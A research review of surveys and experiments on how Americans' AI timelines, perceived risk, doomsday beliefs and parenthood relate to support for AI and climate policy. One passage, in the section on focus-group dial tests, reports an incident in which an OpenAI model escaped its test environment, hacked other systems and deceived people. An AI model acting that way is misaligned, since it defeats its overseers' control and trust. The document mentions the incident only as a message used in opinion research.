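The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways and published the full wording. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase, although the institute wrote all eight questions.

Wording can still change support by several points. Elsey and Moss found 51% support for a pause, lower than the 58% to 61% that YouGov found with three versions of a similar question. They suggest their more neutral description may explain the difference. But one of YouGov's versions also mentioned an opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause. The polls by AP-NORC, the Pew Research Center and Gallup are stronger evidence that the preference for caution is real, since these organisations do not campaign for AI regulation.

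### Timelines and support for costly measures

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the 2023 AIMS survey, Menon and Zhang's 2024 experiment and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey each asked its respondents both when they expected advanced AI and what policies they supported. The Sentience Institute suggests that policymakers should expect more support for AI laws if people think advanced AI is less than five years away, but it does not report a correlation between expected timelines and support. The Future of Life Institute's summary also presents timelines and policy views separately.

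*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the AIMS data to study who supports slowing or banning advanced AI, but did not include respondents' timelines in its models. Other researchers could add them, because the data are public. With 1,099 respondents, a correlation of 0.1 between timelines and support would be distinguishable from chance. A correlation near zero would be harder to interpret, since many respondents were probably guessing the dates, and guesses weaken a correlation. The survey also did not state a price for the policies. The closest test of support for costlier measures would be whether short timelines predict support for bans better than they predict support for slowing down.

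Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support. After adjusting for trust and demographics, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with increases of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. Their measure of risk covered harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations, as well as human extinction, but did not specify when any of these would happen.

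Agreement bias may explain part of these results, because agreeing with the statements raised both the risk score and the score for supporting a ban. One of the three statements about slowing AI was reversed, which may help explain why support for slowing AI was less strongly linked to the risk score. Bullock and colleagues found that a single common factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the answers, below the usual warning level of 50%, but they acknowledge that this check is not definitive.

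Elsey and Moss came closer to measuring when people expect the danger. They estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. They also found that people who saw a higher risk over 50 years were more likely to support a pause, even after adjusting for how worried people were and how much good or harm they expected from AI.

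A more direct test would compare two groups within that 22%: the roughly 200 respondents who saw a substantial risk within 10 years and the roughly 300 who saw one only later. Both groups expect the same kind of harm, so they would differ mainly in when they expect it.

Support for pausing AI does not always rise with expectations of how capable it will become. In Elsey and Moss's survey, women and older people were more doubtful than others that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but also more supportive of a pause.

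### What could produce a correlation without a causal link

If people with shorter timelines turned out to support costlier rules, the reason might be general pessimism rather than the timelines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Pessimists might also say that powerful AI will arrive soon because they often think about it.

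Knowledge of AI could have a similar effect. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored high on AI knowledge expected expert-level AI more often than low scorers did (86% against 59%). They were also more likely to support stronger regulation, according to the institute's full report. Suppose that half of the population are high scorers, and that 80% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers support a law. Even if expectations have no effect on support, 72% of the people who expect expert-level AI will support the law, compared with 65% of those who don't, because a larger share of the first group are high scorers.

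Exposure to AI might work in the opposite direction. Bullock and colleagues measured exposure by combining how often people used AI systems with how often they came across news about AI, and found that people with more exposure were less supportive of slowing AI down. If frequent users also expect faster progress, a survey could show that people who expect faster progress want less regulation, even if that expectation has no effect on their views about regulation.

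Trust is harder to adjust for. In the AIMS data, trust in government to regulate AI had almost no overall correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). But people who trusted government also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and these kinds of trust were associated with opposition to regulation. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more also supported slowing AI more. A link between people's timelines and their support for policy could likewise appear, vanish or change direction depending on which other beliefs researchers include in the model.

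*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The model assumed that views about AI do not influence political alignment, so it could not test whether they do.

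In the United States, the political pattern may have changed. In the 2023 AIMS survey, conservatives were more likely than liberals to support bans, but the two groups did not differ on slowing AI down. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A correlation that came from party loyalty in 2023 could therefore have weakened or reversed.

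Surveys differ on which age group is more cautious about AI. Older people were more supportive of restrictions in the AIMS and Rethink Priorities surveys, and more concerned about AI in the AI Policy Institute's. Younger people were more cautious in the AP-NORC and Fox News polls. The first three used opt-in samples, which are especially inaccurate for young adults, while AP-NORC used a probability-based panel and Fox News drew names at random from a voter file. The questions also differed, but researchers who adjust for age in an opt-in sample may be relying on an age pattern that doesn't exist in the population.

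## People who expect the world to end, and people who become parents

The main surveys of AI timelines do not show how those timelines relate to support for costly policies. The closest substitutes are studies of people who differ in some other belief about the future, including Americans who expect the world to end soon, Christians who believe that Jesus will return, and adults who have just had their first child. If short time horizons make people unwilling to pay for the future, believers in a coming end should support less action than others, and new parents should support more than they did before. New parents do seem to become more supportive. But Americans who think the end is near tend to support more drastic action against global threats, while those who expect God to bring it about support less.

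### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Earlier research on doomsday beliefs mostly concerned how near people thought the end was. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) also measured four other beliefs. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. They recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

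Each participant also read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. Ten per cent of GDP is about $3.1 trillion in the US, and is two and a half times the share that Jones estimates Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic.

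| Belief | What the questions cover | Support for extreme action among people who score high |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Higher |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Probably higher, but accounts differ |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Lower |
| Personal control | How much influence the respondent has over it | Higher |
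| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | Higher among those who think it will be good |

Nearly a third of the participants expected the world to end within their lifetime. The national share could differ, because the team recruited by religion and the religious groups differed a lot in how near they thought the end was. Participants also had different events in mind. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some the destruction of the planet, and others a collapse or transformation of civilisation that may lead to a utopia. Someone who expects AI to replace today's society with a much better one could therefore count as expecting the end of the world.

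The accounts of the study differ on whether believing that humans are causing the end of the world is linked to support for extreme action. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links believing the end is near to both outcomes, but links believing humans are causing it only to seeing the risk as more severe. The link between believing the end is near and supporting action is therefore the safer result, and it is also more relevant to AI timelines.

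### How much the doomsday survey can show

End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds. These shares are large for a survey of attitudes, and correspond to a correlation of about 0.4 between people's answers and the best prediction from those beliefs. But a person can consider a threat severe without wanting to pay to reduce it, so these figures do not show how strongly the beliefs predict willingness to pay.

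The questions about extreme action come closer to measuring willingness to pay, but they mix very different sacrifices. A person who would give up a tenth of national income to prevent a pandemic is willing to pay a great deal, while someone who would overthrow the government may simply dislike it. The link between believing the end is near and supporting extreme action could come partly from people who want upheaval for other reasons and see a looming catastrophe as a good argument for it.

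Agreement bias could also explain part of the results. Billet and colleagues were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good were both more tolerant of risk and more supportive of extreme action to prevent it. Someone who agrees with almost anything would give these answers. The team found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the pattern, but neither is the same as a habit of agreeing. Agreement bias cannot easily explain why people who expected a divine cause supported less action, since it should have raised their support too.

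The researchers randomly assigned which risk people read about, but not what they believed about the end of the world, so the evidence on those beliefs is observational. Years of worry about nuclear war, for example, could lead someone both to believe the end is near and to support drastic action. Petrova reports that the results held after adjustment for neuroticism and conservatism, which makes general anxiety and politics less likely explanations but does not rule out fear of a particular threat.

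UC Irvine presents the findings as a challenge to research suggesting that people who expect an apocalypse have shorter time horizons and care less about the future. The findings are weaker evidence against that research than this implies, because the extreme actions addressed current threats. A woman who expects nuclear war to end the world in 2040 has good reason to spend heavily on preventing it now, but she may see no point in a pension reform whose benefits would begin in 2060. Researchers would have to ask her about the pension reform as well to learn whether her time horizon is short.

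### Belief in the Second Coming and climate policy

The best-known evidence that people who expect the world to end have shorter time horizons comes from attitudes to climate policy. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) compared Americans who believe in the Second Coming, the return of Jesus to Earth, with those who don't. After adjusting for other characteristics, believers were about 12 percentage points less likely to strongly agree that the government should act on global warming.

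Barker and Bearce explain this by how long people expect society to last. Suppose a sea wall costs money today and would protect a city from 2050 to 2150. A voter who expects humanity to continue indefinitely counts a century of protection, while one who expects the world to end in 2060 counts only ten years and may reject the wall even if she cares about the city just as much. Some Christians also believe in the rapture, in which God takes the faithful to heaven before the worst of the suffering, so they may not expect to experience the disaster.

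Even if believing that Jesus will return caused the whole 12-point difference, it would explain only a modest part of American resistance to climate policy. About 55% of Americans hold this belief, so strong support for government action would be roughly 7 points higher (0.55 × 12) if nobody held it.

### Belief is not the same as nearness

Barker and Bearce asked whether Jesus would return "someday", but most people who think he will do not expect it soon. In April 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 adults from its probability-based panel about the end times, and 10% said Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Another 27% believed he would return but were not sure it would happen in their lifetime, and 19% believed he would return but not in their lifetime.

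People who expect an early return are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because they are only about 18% of believers (10 ÷ 55). If only their views were affected, they would have to be about 66 points less likely than non-believers to strongly support action (12 ÷ 0.18), which is hardly plausible. If believers who are unsure of the date were also affected, a gap of about 18 points would be enough. The Barker and Bearce data are from 2006, when the shares may have been somewhat different, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

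People who believe that humanity is living in the end times do not necessarily expect the world to end soon. In the same Pew survey, 39% of adults and 63% of evangelical Protestants said that humanity was living in the end times, but only 21% of evangelicals expected Jesus to return in their lifetime. Many of these evangelicals, like the people who say that human-level AI already exists, seem to accept a dramatic description of the present without expecting much to happen to them.

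People who expect the world to end on a particular date can have very short time horizons. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) studied a group who believed the world would end on 21 May 2011, and offered them prizes payable either before or after that date. The results suggested that the beliefs were sincere and that changing the size of the prizes did not affect people's choices. Someone certain of the date would have no reason to value money paid after it. Very few people are that certain about any future event, and public forecasts of AI are much vaguer.

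### Politics and the wording of the climate question

Belief in the Second Coming is correlated with Republican politics, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Dolan (2013) reported that 76% of Republicans in the 2006 data held the belief. Pew asked about the end times partly to see whether believing in them affected views on the environment, and found a weak link. Pew Research Center's *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* reports that people who think we are living in the end times are "somewhat less likely" to consider climate change a serious problem. Becka Alper, who wrote the report, told Grist that even within the same religious group, Republicans were far less likely than Democrats to consider climate change serious.

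Adjusting for party does not solve the problem completely. Two Republicans may differ in how much they distrust government or scientists, and the more distrustful one may also be more likely to belong to a church that teaches about the end times. The adjusted difference would then include some of the effect of distrust.

The religion scholar Robin Veldman makes a similar objection in *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, published in Religion Dispatches. The statement Barker and Bearce gave respondents combined several claims: global warming is a problem, the government should deal with it, it should do so immediately, and the aim is to prevent devastation and "catastrophic loss of life for future generations". Someone who rejected any one of these could appear not to care about the future. Barker and Bearce tried to account for people who doubted that warming was happening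 by adjusting for distrust of the media, but this is a rough substitute for asking respondents whether they thought it was happening.

Veldman spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians and running focus groups with them. Many distrusted the government on any subject, partly because they blamed it for ending school prayer. In all nine focus groups, participants thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and rejected this because they believed the Bible, not science, foretold how the world would end. The word "catastrophic" may therefore have put off people who would have supported the same policy if it were described in milder language.

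Most of the people Veldman met also rejected the idea that the end times were a reason to do nothing. They had bank accounts and sent their children to college. One woman said that Christians look forward to the end times but still have a duty to take care of the world. Veldman saw little environmental effort beyond recycling, so they may not have acted on this duty much. Even so, their attitude is hard to reconcile with the claim that believers in general discount the future.

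The exception was a small-town Pentecostal church whose pastor listed current events as signs that the end times were near. Members described environmental damage as part of God's plan, and one woman said of climate research that "you're just wasting all that money". They believed the end was both near and unstoppable, and either belief could have caused their apathy. A few focus groups cannot show how common such views are, but they suggest that the shortened-horizon explanation applies to far fewer people than all those who believe in the Second Coming.

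The idea became popular on thin evidence. In *The End-Time Apathy Hypothesis*, a chapter of a book on evangelicals and climate change, Veldman traces it to James Watt, who ran the US Department of the Interior under Ronald Reagan. In 1981, newspapers reported that Watt had said he did not know how many generations would pass before the Lord returned. Environmentalists took the remark as a justification for neglecting natural resources, but Watt never defended his policies on religious grounds. Al Gore later made the same claim about Christians and cited only one person as evidence.

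### How parenthood changes support for climate policy

All these studies compare different people, who may disagree about policy for many reasons besides their view of the future. Research on patience has the same problem. Early surveys found little connection between patience and policy views, while some newer ones have found that patient people support more spending on disaster preparation. Researchers usually adjust for age and income, but these might help make people patient, so the adjustment can hide a real effect as well as remove a false one.

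*Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian, 2024) avoids much of this difficulty by following the same people as they become parents. Parents have more reason to care about the distant future because their children will live in it. The data come from a survey of 9,500 American adults who were interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Over that period, 187 of them became parents for the first time, through birth or adoption.

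To illustrate the difference-in-differences method, suppose that support for climate action among new parents rises from 50% before the birth to 57% afterwards, while support among similar people without children rises from 52% to 55%. The method subtracts the second rise (3 points) from the first (7 points), so the estimated effect of parenthood is 4 points. The initial gap between the groups does not affect the estimate, and neither does anything that moved both groups equally, such as a hot summer. The estimate does assume that, without the births, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

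To make that assumption more believable, Gazmararian matched new parents with people who had similar histories of education, income, employment, marriage, home ownership, religion and politics. Parenthood raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points, and different versions of the analysis gave estimates from 2.6 to 6.1. The increase lasted at least two years and began to weaken two to four years after the birth, though few of the new parents had children early enough for this later estimate to be precise.

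Gazmararian used a placebo test to check whether people who later had a child were already moving towards climate action before the birth, which would mean that parenthood could not be the cause. The earlier wave of the survey showed no such movement. People who already had children did not become more supportive either, so a political message aimed at parents in general is an unlikely explanation. To overturn the result, a hidden factor would have to be more than three times as strongly related to parenthood and climate views as marriage or Democratic partisanship is.

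The reverse explanation, that views about the climate affect who has children, is also weak. In a 2021 Pew survey, only 5% of childless adults under 50 named climate change as a reason for not having children. If worried people avoided parenthood, new parents would tend to be less worried than average, but that alone should not make their support rise after a birth.

Still, 4.3% of 187 people is only about eight, so the estimate would look noticeably different if a handful of new parents had changed their answers for unrelated reasons. Other research on parenthood and the environment is mixed, and a New Zealand study that followed people over time found no effect. The question about climate action also combined whether climate change is a serious problem with whether action is urgent, and it named no cost. A new father might have become more worried about the climate without becoming more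 willing to pay higher taxes.

### Reminding people of their children

People who become parents sleep less, face higher bills and make new friends, as well as gaining a reason to think about the decades ahead. Gazmararian therefore ran two survey experiments, both of which included costs, to test whether thinking about children was enough to change people's time horizons and policy views.

In 2023, researchers asked half of a sample of 2,006 American adults to think about their children, or to imagine having some. Everyone then said how willing they were to give up something today so that the next generation would be better off, and to pay higher taxes to fight climate change for the same reason. Thinking about children raised willingness to make sacrifices by 0.17 standard deviations, and also raised willingness to pay higher taxes.

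The two questions were very similar because both were about a sacrifice today for the next generation. People who felt more generous when answering one would probably feel the same when answering the other, whether or not their time horizon had changed. The 2024 experiment reduced this problem. Some of its 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children, and unrelated questions separated the writing, the questions about time horizons and the questions about climate policy. None of the later questions mentioned future generations.

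The writing task lengthened parents' time horizons by 0.11 standard deviations. If researchers picked one parent at random from each group, the one who had done the writing would have the longer horizon about 53% of the time. Support for climate policy also rose on a combined measure of two questions about taxes and one about paying more for renewable energy, but the effects on the separate questions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

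Gazmararian estimated that longer time horizons explained part of the increase in support in both experiments. Researchers can't test this calculation's assumption that nothing else affected both people's horizons and their policy views. For example, reminding parents of their children might also make them feel more protective or responsible. The 2024 result was more sensitive to such possibilities than the 2023 result. The experiments make it more believable that caring about the future affects willingness to pay, but they suggest a brief reminder has a small effect. Having a child to think about every day could have a larger one.

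### Control over the outcome, and concern for those who live with it

The two studies measured different beliefs, which is why the results for believers in the Second Coming and for people who expect the world to end soon look contradictory. Someone can believe that Jesus will return and end the world without expecting it to happen soon. Barker and Bearce's believers are therefore more like the people in the survey by Billet and colleagues who believe strongly that the end will have a divine cause, and both groups support less action. Billet's team measured closeness separately and found that people who thought the end was nearer tended to support more action.

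The likely reason is that people will not pay to prevent something they consider inevitable. Members of the Pentecostal church thought nobody could stop God's plan, so they saw research as a waste of money. People who felt some personal control over the end of the world were more willing to support drastic action. Someone who thinks the legislature is too slow to pass an AI law in time reasons the same way as the church members.

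People without religious beliefs can be fatalistic too. Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, surveyed 2,053 Americans online in April 2024 and reported the results on the CPS Blog. Goods measured an "apocalyptic mindset", the belief that America's future is bleak and beyond anyone's control, and found it more common among people who were not Christian. The third of respondents who held this belief most strongly were about 10% less motivated to vote than the rest, and people with stronger views also took part less in campaigns and rallies. The scale combined bleakness with lack of control, so the results don't show which one mattered. Still, they suggest that expecting a bad future does not always make people act.

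Having a baby can mean that someone the parent loves will be alive when the seas rise, even though it doesn't change when that will happen or what a government can do about it. For a policy that prevents harm in 2070, this could matter more than a change in the expected date of the harm, but most adults already have a selfish reason to pay for a policy that prevents harm next year.

These ideas fit most of the findings, but nobody has tested them together. They do not explain why people who think the end will be good support extreme action to prevent it, or show how much it matters how soon people expect the end once they believe something can be done. Researchers studying AI could find out by asking three questions alongside the expected date: whether people could still prevent a disaster, whether the respondent trusts anyone to do it, and who would suffer if prevention failed. Two people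 who both expect dangerous AI by 2030 may disagree about safety spending, for example, because one thinks competition between companies makes the outcome inevitable.

The existing data provide little evidence about AI in particular. The survey by Billet and colleagues spread 1,409 participants over five kinds of risk, so only about 280 answered questions about technology, and those questions covered disinformation as well as AI. A sample of that size is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12 or more between closeness and support for action, but not to determine whether the link is somewhat stronger or weaker for AI than for war or disease.

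## Experiments that tell people advanced AI is near

Menon and Zhang's experiment, published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, is still the closest test of whether AI timelines affect support for policy. Their texts hardly changed when readers expected advanced AI or which policies they supported, so the study provides little evidence about how a real change in expectations would affect that support.

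### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into a control group, which read no timeline, and three groups that each read a different date for "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). All three texts described experts who expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions.

Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs. They also rated their confidence in these estimates, their worry about losing work, and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation, funding for job retraining, and more money for AI research.

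According to the abstract, which UC Merced reproduces, shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a timeline, the combined group was more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

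The UC Merced press release gives a slightly different account. It says people who read shorter timelines were a little more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The abstract is more reliable, and a simple explanation that fits it is that all three texts raised worry by a similar small amount. Chance could then easily make one comparison with the control group significant and leave the other two just short of significance.

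Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

In their earlier 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe varied the time frame in an optimistic statement about automation and jobs. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports no significant difference in agreement across time frames, although automation should threaten more jobs over a longer period. One possible reason is that people expect disruption in the first ten years and institutions to adapt after that.

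### How large an effect the study could have missed

Menon and Zhang's null result makes large effects of the texts unlikely, but not small ones. Each group had about 610 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of that size, the true difference must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

The square root is the standard error of the difference. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to pass that threshold four times out of five. If half of the control group supported a policy, an effect of 0.16 standard deviations would change support by about 8 percentage points.

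If the measured difference was exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.11 standard deviations, or 5 to 6 points either way. Reading about an early date is therefore unlikely to raise support by 10 points, but the study could easily have missed a 4-point rise. Becoming a parent raised support for climate action by 4.3 points in Gazmararian's data, and an experiment with groups of 610 would miss an effect of that size about two-thirds of the time.

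Pooling the three groups only slightly lowers the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect, from 0.16 to 0.13 standard deviations, because the control group stays the same size. To halve the original 0.16 to 0.08 in a comparison of two dates, Menon and Zhang would have needed four times as many people.

### Texts that barely change beliefs

These limits apply to the effect of reading the text, and the effect of believing it could be much larger. If the text persuades one reader in five and has no effect on the others, the average change in the group is only a fifth of the change among those it persuaded. To produce an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, the persuaded readers would have to change by 0.8, which is like support rising from 50% to 90%. A strong effect of belief on policy views could therefore easily go undetected.

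The same problem appears when beliefs are measured in years. Suppose people who read the 2026 text expected job loss one year earlier, on average, than people who read the 2060 text, and both groups supported retraining equally. The uncertainty of 0.11 standard deviations would then apply to a one-year difference in expectations. If support changes in proportion to the expected date, a ten-year difference could raise or lower support by as much as 1.1 standard deviations, a range that excludes almost no possible effect.

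Economists often estimate the effect of a belief by dividing a text's effect on behaviour by its effect on the belief. The method works only if the text clearly changes the belief and affects behaviour in no other way. Menon and Zhang's texts barely changed when people expected advanced AI to arrive, so the divisor would be close to zero.

Some readers also had little reason to revise their estimates. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median American who gave a date expected human-level AI in about five years. Someone with that view in March 2024 would have learned almost nothing from a text about 2030, but would have had reason to expect it much later after reading the 2060 text. Someone who expected AI never to replace many workers would have had reason to expect this sooner after reading any of the texts. Comparisons with the control group combine these readers.

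### Whether people believed the forecast

Disbelief is a likely reason that expected dates changed little. The 2026 text relied on expert predictions, which many people give little weight. Readers who doubted it were right, since AI has not caused widespread job loss in 2026.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they react to each part. The first script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

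For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The second-round groups found catastrophic risk plausible, whereas people in the first round had dismissed it as conjecture. A real event seems to persuade people who distrust forecasts. However, the incident may not explain the whole improvement, because the script also changed in other ways and the two rounds were not a randomised comparison.

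Longer arguments may also work better than a short text. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

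Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also asked people to estimate the chance of disaster rather than its date.

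A better experiment on timelines could use an hour of argument or a real incident instead of a paragraph of text. But either would probably also change how dangerous people think AI is, and the more persuasive the material, the harder it is to attribute its effect only to a change in when people expect advanced AI.

### Whether concern leads to support for policy

Alternatively, people may have believed the warning but seen no reason to change their policy views. This fits three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which people learned about the threat of automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), this did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for technological disruption, or reduce opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation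 was a greater threat to jobs.

People may see losing a job as their own problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected threats to their own work with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who reasons this way might believe a prediction that AI will replace accountants by 2030 and sign up for a course without wanting the government to act.

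Other studies have linked concern to policy preferences. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) presents experimental evidence that fear of automation makes workers demand higher taxes and more redistribution. These workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation, contrary to what the focus groups suggest.

The kind of policy seems to matter. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguished policies that compensate workers from policies that hold technology back. They found that people who worried about technology wanted to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

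*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, provides similar evidence. Beliefs about who will win and lose from AI predicted support for policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt. If greater worry increases this preference, Menon and Zhang's texts should have raised support for limits on automation more than support for a basic income or retraining.

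The texts may have raised concern too little to produce a detectable effect on support for policy. Suppose they raised concern by 0.15 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of concern raises support for a policy by half a standard deviation. The second effect would be about as strong as the association Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for slowing AI. Support would then rise by 0.075 standard deviations, well below the 0.13 that the pooled comparison could reliably detect. A rise in concern without a measurable rise in support is therefore weak evidence that people see no connection between the two.

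Menon and Zhang connect their result to other research, including work on climate change, in which making a risk feel closer did not increase support for reducing it. But several small studies with the same weakness could all miss a modest effect, so the precision of the null results matters more than their number.

### A larger experiment in three countries

A much larger experiment shows that a short political text can change what people want the government to do about AI, even when the text mentions no date. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). About 3,300 were in a control group. The others read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation.

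People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and they could reread it. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose from nine policies. They could also say they were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table compares each group with the control group, where 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign.

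| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The groups were more than four times as large as Menon and Zhang's, so effects of this size were easier to detect. The 6.7-point rise is about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with 610 people in each group would detect an effect that large only about two times in three, and the balanced statement's 4-point effect less than one time in three. Sample size may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

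The pessimistic politician promised policies to protect workers as well as making a forecast, so some people may have come to support those policies without becoming more worried. Menon and Zhang's texts, by contrast, left readers to decide what a forecast meant for policy. Researchers could separate the effects of the forecast and the promise by giving some people only the forecast.

Demand for intervention did not consistently lead to support for particular measures, perhaps because people can want the government to act on AI without knowing which policy would help. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution. The pessimistic statement led to more support for a robot tax than the optimistic one did, while the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for innovation tax credits.

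The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, which suggests that the pessimistic statement affected their policy views through concern about society. Giving someone a date for advanced AI could affect her policy views in the same way, even if she remains confident about her own job.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. The smaller sample could have hidden a small lasting effect, and Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, which both happened between the surveys, could have affected the answers. Still, the effect of reading a single statement probably fades before a legislature could pass a law.

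### Whether people already had firm views

Many people in the three-country experiment had no firm beliefs about automation, although Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about it "stubborn". Before reading anything, all participants described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting jobs. About 29% gave answers that amounted to "don't know", and only another 29% expressed a view with high certainty.

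People who already had a view could also change their minds. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced statements increased mentions of job losses, mostly among those who started out optimistic. If firm beliefs had been the main obstacle, people who disagreed with a statement should have resisted it most.

Beliefs about dates may still be firm. A person may be unsure whether AI will create or destroy jobs but quite confident that nothing dramatic will happen by 2026. She may also have long opposed a basic income because of its cost, and a forecast about AI would not necessarily change her mind. Menon and Zhang's result could reflect firm views about dates or particular policies, even though broader opinions on AI are easy to change.

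People may also appear stubborn because they aren't paying attention. When Battiston and colleagues kept only people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the statements, most of the effects roughly doubled. Careless reading probably hides some of the effect of any short text, though the careful readers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Intended and actual signatures

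Across the three-country sample, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3%, or roughly 340 people, did. Around one in 14 of those who said they would sign followed through. The balanced petition received 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%.

Signing was harder than it had to be because people had to leave for another website, through a link that the polling company allowed only at the end of the survey. Some probably lost interest rather than changed their minds. Even so, a signature takes only a few minutes and costs no money. Policies that raise taxes or delay useful products impose much larger burdens, so survey answers about them may overstate willingness to pay at least as badly.

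The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign the petition. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so the effect on actual signing is unknown.

### Messages about extinction

Most of these experiments concern unemployment. Their results do not easily apply to policies against catastrophe, because a basic income or retraining would not help someone who expects AI to kill them. Limits on automation might slow AI down, but someone who fears an engineered pandemic would want a more specific measure. Menon and Zhang's null result would therefore not settle whether short timelines raise support for safety testing or a pause.

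In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about extinction with messages on other themes, to find ones that would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

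Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six themes.

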